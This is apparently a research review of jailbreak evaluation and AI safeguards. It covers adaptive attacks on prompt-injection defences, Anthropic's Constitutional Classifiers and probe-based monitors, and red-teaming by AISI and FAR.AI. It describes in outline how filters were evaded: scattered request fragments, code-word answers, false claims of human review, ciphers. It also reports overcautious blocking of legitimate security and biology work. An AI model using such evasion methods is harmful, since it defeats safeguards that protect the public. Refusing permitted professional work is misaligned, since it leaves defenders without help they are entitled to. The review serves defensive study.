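An answer can also look dangerous but be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to give false information instead of refusing, and ran six evaluators on them. The share labelled as successful jailbreaks ranged from 42.2%, for their own evaluator, which checks each step against web sources, to 95.5% for StrongREJECT. The correct share would be zero if every answer were wrong, but they did not separately verify this. When they applied their evaluator to a sample of answers that existing benchmarks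 had counted as successes, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sample on three of the four benchmarks.

Evaluators also differed in how often they detected steps in an impossible order. Wu and colleagues rearranged ordinary how-to instructions so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the instructions it had originally accepted. A plain language-model judge changed its verdict in 71.9% of cases, but also in 26.6% of cases where the new order was workable. The corresponding figures for Wu and colleagues' own evaluator were 61.0% and 9.6%.

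The right judge of whether a jailbreak succeeded depends on the purpose of the test, and is not always the strictest one. A developer checking a model's refusal training would want to count a faulty recipe for poison as a failure to refuse. Someone estimating the danger to the public needs to know whether the recipe works. Published attack success rates often don't separate failures to refuse from answers that would work.

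### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The designers of a defence usually know the standard attacks and may have trained the defence on them. For this reason, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

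Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. One, RPO, adds a protective instruction that its designers optimised against known attacks. Two automated attacks on it succeeded on 96% and 98% of HarmBench requests. The success rate against the other, circuit breakers, was 100%. The remaining ten defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email. The attacker and victim differ from those in a jailbreak, but the defences use similar techniques.

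Seven of these ten were tested on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both a standard fixed attack and an adaptive search:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Trained detector | 15% | 90% |
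| PromptGuard | Trained detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Trained detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 0% | 89% |

The adaptive search defeated PIGuard and MELON in most cases, even though both appeared to block the fixed attack completely. PIGuard did give some protection. Among the other three defences against prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, and attacks on StruQ and Data Sentinel succeeded in every case.

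Nasr and colleagues also ran a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios where they could be compared with the automated search, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the human advantage came from the number of contestants. A defence can stop nearly every attempt and still be beaten when many people try. Most submissions failed, and against MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any of the six models tested.

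These experiments tested whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it would be for a criminal to break them. The attackers had ample computing power, could sometimes see a detector's confidence scores, and did not risk being banned. But they often didn't need many attempts. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failures with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also gave little lasting protection. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used.

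### Three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests

Recent models resist many of the older techniques. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. Uncensored open-weight models generated the adaptive and persuasive attacks. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

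| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and stock role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The rates for fixed disguises count each of the six disguises per request as a separate attempt, whereas an adaptive search could try several prompts and still count as one attempt. Even if every success with a fixed disguise involved a different request, only 1.0% of requests would have succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, which is still far below the rates for adaptive attacks.

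Developers have evidently closed many of the gaps in coverage that Wei and colleagues exploited with encodings in 2023. The attacks that still work mostly give the request a plausible purpose or setting, which is harder to train against because honest requests have them too. Successful searches usually needed only one or two refinements, and no human expert took part.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models but had the highest combined failure rate for persuasion and adaptive search, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Their weaknesses also differed. Opus 4.8 failed on 21.9% of attempts to get help with software exploits, while neither Fable model failed on any. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation.

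Some of Fable 5's advantage came from empty replies. It returned a non-empty answer to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, with 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Success rates for persuasion still differed, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. An attacker gains nothing from an empty reply, so the original rates measure protection better, though the adjusted rates are more informative about how the models behave when they do reply.

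The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five judges must confirm a flagged answer. With two votes required, Opus 4.8 is slightly worse, at 9.91% against 9.75%. With all five required, Fable 5.1's rate is three times as high as Opus 4.8's, at 4.11% against 1.37%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. One judge confirmed 66.5% of the answers that the initial scoring had flagged, while another confirmed only 20.0%.

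Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, using a newer attacking model, which may account for part of its poor result. No one has checked a large sample of the judgments by hand. In a small manual check of jailbreaks that the judges had confirmed unanimously, about a fifth of the answers opened like refusals or cautious educational material and then supplied what the attacker wanted, so a judge that looked only at the opening words would have missed them.

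### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

If an attacker has to disguise a request in a complicated way, the model may do the task badly. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. They tried eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions with known answers. The tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. A developer might hope to count the tax as extra protection.

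Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy less as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the accuracy of the answers on five sets of biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts attacking real safeguards. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it was more accurate than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions.

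Much of the difference came from codes and ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, while stronger models could decode it and still had enough capacity left to answer. One automated attack that leaves the question unaltered reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It also evaded Anthropic's safety classifiers on nearly all of a small set of test prompts.

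Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on harder tasks. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. This result is somewhat reassuring, because making a weapon is more like a long task than a multiple-choice test.

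The experiment measured the quality of answers separately from whether the jailbreaks got past safeguards, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The questions were also harmless, so the result depends on quality falling by a similar amount on harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this loss of quality, the "jailbreak tax", when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for the strongest models, at least until someone has tested the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

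### Refusing too much

Refusing more requests always lowers the attack success rate, so researchers also test models on collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Luo and Han name XSTest and OR-Bench as examples. The score is the share of these requests that a model refuses. Other benchmarks measure whether a defence makes ordinary answers worse.

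Defences can greatly reduce a model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard, the detector that had best resisted the adaptive search. PIGuard may lose this resistance if a company adjusts it to bring false positives down to a tolerable rate. Prompt Sandwiching left the completion rate almost unchanged at 73% but offered hardly any protection.

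Some studies measure only a defence's benefit. Niloy and Rahaman found that a standing instruction reminding the model to refuse harmful requests reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. They used just 20 prompts per model and the judge with the apostrophe problem. More importantly, they did not test how often the instruction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the results don't show whether it is worth using. Similarly, all of Franco's requests were harmful, so the study cannot show whether Fable 5 is equally silent with honest users.

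Training models to give safe partial answers aims to avoid this trade-off. In the experiment that changed only the safety training, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts related to wrongdoing. They rated 90% of answers as safe for the model trained to give safe partial answers, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They judged the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Yuan and colleagues tested their own company's method, but the reviewers did not know which model had written which answer and did not see OpenAI's policy.

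Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and concluded that no defence seems to offer the best balance everywhere, although some combinations greatly reduced jailbreaks with little harm to ordinary use. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 attacks and 63 defences, and recommend measuring how much a defence adds to the model's existing refusals. Otherwise, a low attack success rate may be due to the model, with the defence contributing only delays and false positives.

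### What a benchmark score can support

A high attack success rate is strong evidence of a weakness if the judge is sound, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of safety. If a model refuses all 510 requests in a benchmark, its true failure rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only for requests drawn in the same way as those 510, and an attacker can choose different ones. Developers can also train on public benchmarks, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test.

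Scores are more useful for comparing versions of a model under identical conditions. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the success rate of persuasion rose sharply across all requests. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement, and a developer that tested only for the earlier weakness would have missed the increased vulnerability to persuasion.

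Checking only the final answer is not enough for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Mia and colleagues found that a filter could make the final response safe even after the model had made unsafe plans or used its tools unsafely.

Most benchmarks also test the model without the rest of the service. Franco did not model output filters or account monitoring, which would lower an attacker's chances in practice.

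## Red-team trials of input and output filters

When refusal training fails, a filter can still block the harmful answer. Some of the most detailed public evidence on how well filters withstand human attackers comes from Anthropic, which has offered outsiders cash prizes for beating its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where one successful attack could do great harm and few legitimate users need detailed answers.

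### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company built the first version. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, they then generated many requests and answers covering everything on the list. They translated some of these, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and used the results to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The training data also included harmless queries from a contractor, to reduce false positives. The system blocks an exchange if either classifier's score passes a threshold that the developer sets.

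A filter trained on examples generated from written rules is quick to revise. If attackers find a new way to disguise harmful requests, or the filter keeps blocking pharmacology students, the developer can amend the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter.

### The first trials

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version.

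People usually quote figures from automated tests of this lighter version, not from the trial with human attackers. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that Claude's own refusals had missed. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

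In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's technique borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer. The other two used jailbreaks that did not meet the contest's criteria for universality.

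Anthropic's challenge produced a universal jailbreak only after five days. The prizes may have mattered as well as the time, since Anthropic did not announce them until the third day. It offered $10,000 to the first person to finish and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that a real attacker would have had more difficulty than the participants. An automated grader told participants almost at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated persistent users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

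### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate filters for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered fragments of a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in code words, so that the output looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the request. Two attacks like these lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. However, Zhu and colleagues found with newer models that developers can't rely on such losses in accuracy as a safeguard.

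Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. It performed better against red teamers but cost about 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that checks every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious. Because the smaller classifier does not refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without troubling users.

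In the final version, an even cheaper check called a linear probe takes the place of the small classifier. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, it computes long lists of numbers, known as activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights, and *b* is a constant. A high *z* suggests that the exchange is harmful. One odd word can produce a high score by accident, so the system uses a running average of the score over recent words. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly but has only one label for the whole text, so training gives most weight to the passages that the probe scores highest for harm. This is meant to keep the probe from learning to treat harmless openings as suspicious.

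A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or part of a word. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. On attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with this classifier's than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did with each other. Defence in depth needs this kind of independence, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone.

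Anthropic ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so it would have allowed more than 99% of the escalated exchanges.

### How the four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues offered maximum prizes of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. To grade the answers, they had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used language models to turn its answers into a checklist of important details. A jailbreak succeeded on a question if its answer earned at least half the unguarded model's score. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

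| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that succeeded on all eight | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

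The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the statistically insignificant increase from the 2025 sample. On live traffic, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

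An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. If one request in 200 were close to the subjects the filter screens for, and all the refusals fell among those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter blocked 10% of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

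Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop. No jailbreak succeeded on all eight questions, which is the basis for the claim that nobody found a universal one. But elsewhere the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The high-risk jailbreak succeeded on at least six of the eight, so it was universal by that definition.

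The counts are also too small to rank the designs with much confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The evidence is better for the three newer systems combined, where testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions over the course of the trials.

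### Prizes, hours and target questions

A trial in which nobody succeeds only puts an upper limit on how often testers could succeed. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, then finding none in 1,736 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half. The calculation also counts every hour equally, although one specialist may achieve far more in a hundred hours than a hundred beginners working an hour each.

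The prize affects who takes part and how long they persist. In the first trial, the top prize divided by the total hours participants spent came to at most $5 an hour. Some people take part for the challenge or the reputation, but a specialist who needed to be paid would have had better-paid work available. A state could employ several such specialists for months.

Later attacks on these classifiers show that results depend heavily on who the attackers are. Experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional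 Classifiers, although it triggered many flags that monitoring across requests could detect. FAR.AI has also bypassed layered input and output filters in its own research.

Which questions a jailbreak answers also matters, because someone pursuing a particular weapon needs help only with the steps they can't manage alone. A jailbreak that answered three of the eight questions would not count as high-risk in Anthropic's trials, but it could be enough for an attacker who needed only those three answers. An answer can also earn half the checklist score and still omit something essential. The checklist measures detail, not whether a novice could carry out the instructions.

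Despite these limits, the trials are good evidence that the filters make jailbreaking much more laborious. The automated searches that Nasr and colleagues ran against other defences typically succeeded within a few dozen queries. People competing for money sent about 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final system and found one high-risk jailbreak. The tests differ in many ways, but the gap in query counts is very large.

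Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a filter could themselves act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was, so they recommend testing the complete service. They also recommend repeating the human trials regularly, because a filter that developers tune only against synthetic attacks may not work well against other kinds.

### The safety margin

Requests about cybersecurity are harder to filter than requests about nerve agents because many honest professionals need the same help as attackers. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

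Fable 5's cyber classifiers distinguish between four categories of request, which Anthropic described in July:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks on a client's network, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
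| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, and these blocked requests make up the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

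The margin also gives the developer some room for error. If a jailbreak gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the attacker may obtain only something harmless, such as a flaw that older models can also find. The attacker has to get much further to reach the exploits and malware that the filter is meant to block. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

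Fixing even a minor jailbreak can increase false positives. After one such jailbreak led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June, Anthropic trained an additional classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the service normally tells the user and passes the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user may still get a useful answer, which makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

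Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers usually detect the subject and trigger the fallback. It calls the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. That is less time than participants spent in the first Constitutional Classifiers trial.

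Falling back to a weaker model limits an attacker to what that model can do, but it may still give harmful answers, as Opus 4.8 did to some of Franco's requests for software exploits. The protection therefore depends on how much less Opus 4.8 can do for an attacker and on which requests it refuses.

Telling users about a block weakens security because it also tells attackers that their latest attempt failed. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that were also meant to stop people from using it to help rival companies build advanced AI models. In an explanation quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, Anthropic said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. Users objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguards visible. It warned Fortune (2026) that its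 work on the classifiers might increase false positives.

### The cost to security professionals

The average of 5% of sessions is a poor guide to the experience of people who work in security all day. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes two security specialists. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the weaker model. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so Suiche was describing a false positive by the company's own rules. These are individual complaints from the first days after launch and do not show how often such mistakes happened.

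Delays can be more serious during an attack. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security firm Cisco Talos, reports that when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, its usual commercial model refused to help with the forensic work. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and few organisations could have switched as easily.

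Bianco argues that attackers don't face this penalty, since they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them. This is a strong objection to blocking low-risk requests. If other tools can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it does little to hinder attackers but may slow down defenders whose routines depend on the model.

The objection is weaker for abilities that other models lack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, relays a security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested. An attacker could not simply get those bugs from another model. Blocking such abilities also deprives defenders of them, which is why Anthropic offers Mythos to professionals who pass its verification programmes. For everyone else,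 the case for the filter depends on how long Mythos keeps its advantage over other models. Etay Maor of Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers but unlikely to stop those with time and resources.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then consulted experts, rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%, which mostly helped people with health or educational questions. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

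Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reduced blocking further. Pogorelec reports that in early testing it blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. The classifiers still block simulated attacks, exploit writing and most biology research.

Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. This is plausible, because a classifier that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce false positives without letting more attacks through, whereas moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. But robustness is harder to check than a reduction in false positives. A company can count blocked requests within days of a release. Serious jailbreaks are so rare, with only one found in a campaign of 198,000 queries, that detecting even a doubling in their rate would require a much larger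 trial.

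## Testing of finished models by outside evaluators

Anthropic chose the questions, prizes and grading in the trials of its own filters. Outside evaluators can test several companies' models with the same method. Some are government bodies that get access to models before release, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, and its US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

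### What government testers do

A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards, so testers may switch them off. According to OpenAI, AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. In a safeguard test, the safeguards stay on and the testers pose as attackers. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built for hacking tests. That result makes a jailbreak of those models more valuable to a criminal, but it doesn't show how hard one is to find.

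Safeguard testers often get much more help than a real attacker would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI had the exact wording of the company's rules, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This help partly makes up for testers having less time than a criminal, who can probe a public service for months.

Outside evaluators usually test a model in rounds. They report the jailbreaks they find, the developer tries to reproduce and block them, and the evaluators attack again. The developer decides when to release the model. The public may learn of the results only from a paragraph or two in the developer's system card, the document that describes a model's risks and safeguards.

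### How testing changed Anthropic's classifiers

Government testing led Anthropic to redesign its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two government bodies attacked successive versions over about a year, some before deployment on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them prototypes, design documents, a record of known weaknesses, detailed content rules and live classifier scores.

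It also supplied models with every level of protection, including none. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They could judge jailbroken answers by comparing them with the unprotected model's.

Some weaknesses needed only a patch. An early classifier could miss a harmful exchange if the text falsely claimed that a person had reviewed it, and Anthropic closed that gap. It also improved its detection of disguised text after attacks that used ciphers. But one universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that exposed a whole class of weaknesses, so Anthropic restructured the system instead of blocking that single attack. The company does not name the new design, but the exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described in 2026 is a likely candidate because it judges an answer together with the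 request.

The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by repeatedly refining it. Anthropic said it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

All this comes from the developer's account, which doesn't include success rates from before and after the changes. The account is good evidence that the tests led the developer to change the product, but it doesn't show how much safer the product became.

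### How long experts need

AISI's main measure of a safeguard is the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Answers obtained through these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

For some models, though, jailbreaking had become much harder. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Jailbreaking the older system took 10 minutes of expert time, while the newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

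The comparison slightly overstates the newer system's improvement, because AISI spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a public jailbreak for the older system and the 7 hours inventing a new one for the newer system. Still, AISI would presumably have used a public jailbreak against the newer system if one had worked, so the lack of a working one is a real improvement.

Protection was much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies said that the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI's explanation is that developers build some monitors for a single subject, and that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying honest users. Companies also differed, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

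AISI found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a linear relationship with capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The competition was about attacks on AI agents, so the figure may be different for requests about weapons. Davies saw a slight upward trend, but thought it far too small to explain a fortyfold rise in attack time, which he credited to the companies' investment in classifiers and training.

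Greater capability in the main model can help the attacker. If the main model understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not, the attacker can use that language or code to get past the monitor. Ball and colleagues' proof about filters weaker than the model relies on the same kind of capability gap.

Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. It depends on the experts' skill and access, and a novice would probably need far longer. AISI's published comparisons also cover only a few unnamed systems.

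AISI argues that safeguards are useful even though its own staff can always beat them, because they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall, so that ability will eventually be available without safeguards. Until then, strong safeguards on the most capable models give defenders a chance to use the ability first and prepare for its misuse.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

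In 2026, AISI's experts could still break the cybersecurity safeguards of leading models within hours. The Decoder reports that they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over many steps.

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak caused almost no loss of capability (the "jailbreak tax"). With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made further changes. Four private red-teaming organisations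 also tested the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. This undermines one of OpenAI's main arguments, that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and would become slow and costly if each one needed its own jailbreak. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The zero success rate on CyberGym applies only to the one attack that OpenAI had studied and blocked.

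OpenAI's tests of its own monitoring system also suggest that misuse is harder to guard against in cybersecurity than in biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. The two sets of examples may not be equally difficult, so the gap is only suggestive.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

FAR.AI's leaderboard, which appeared in July 2026, compares developers by name, which AISI's trends report avoids. Timm and colleagues tested flagship models from four companies on 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each domain were technical questions with no stated motive, and half were openly malicious.

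The models refused nearly all of these requests when FAR.AI sent them without jailbreaks, and differed widely only when it used jailbreaks. In the tests without jailbreaks, FAR.AI tried each of the 360 requests ten times. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

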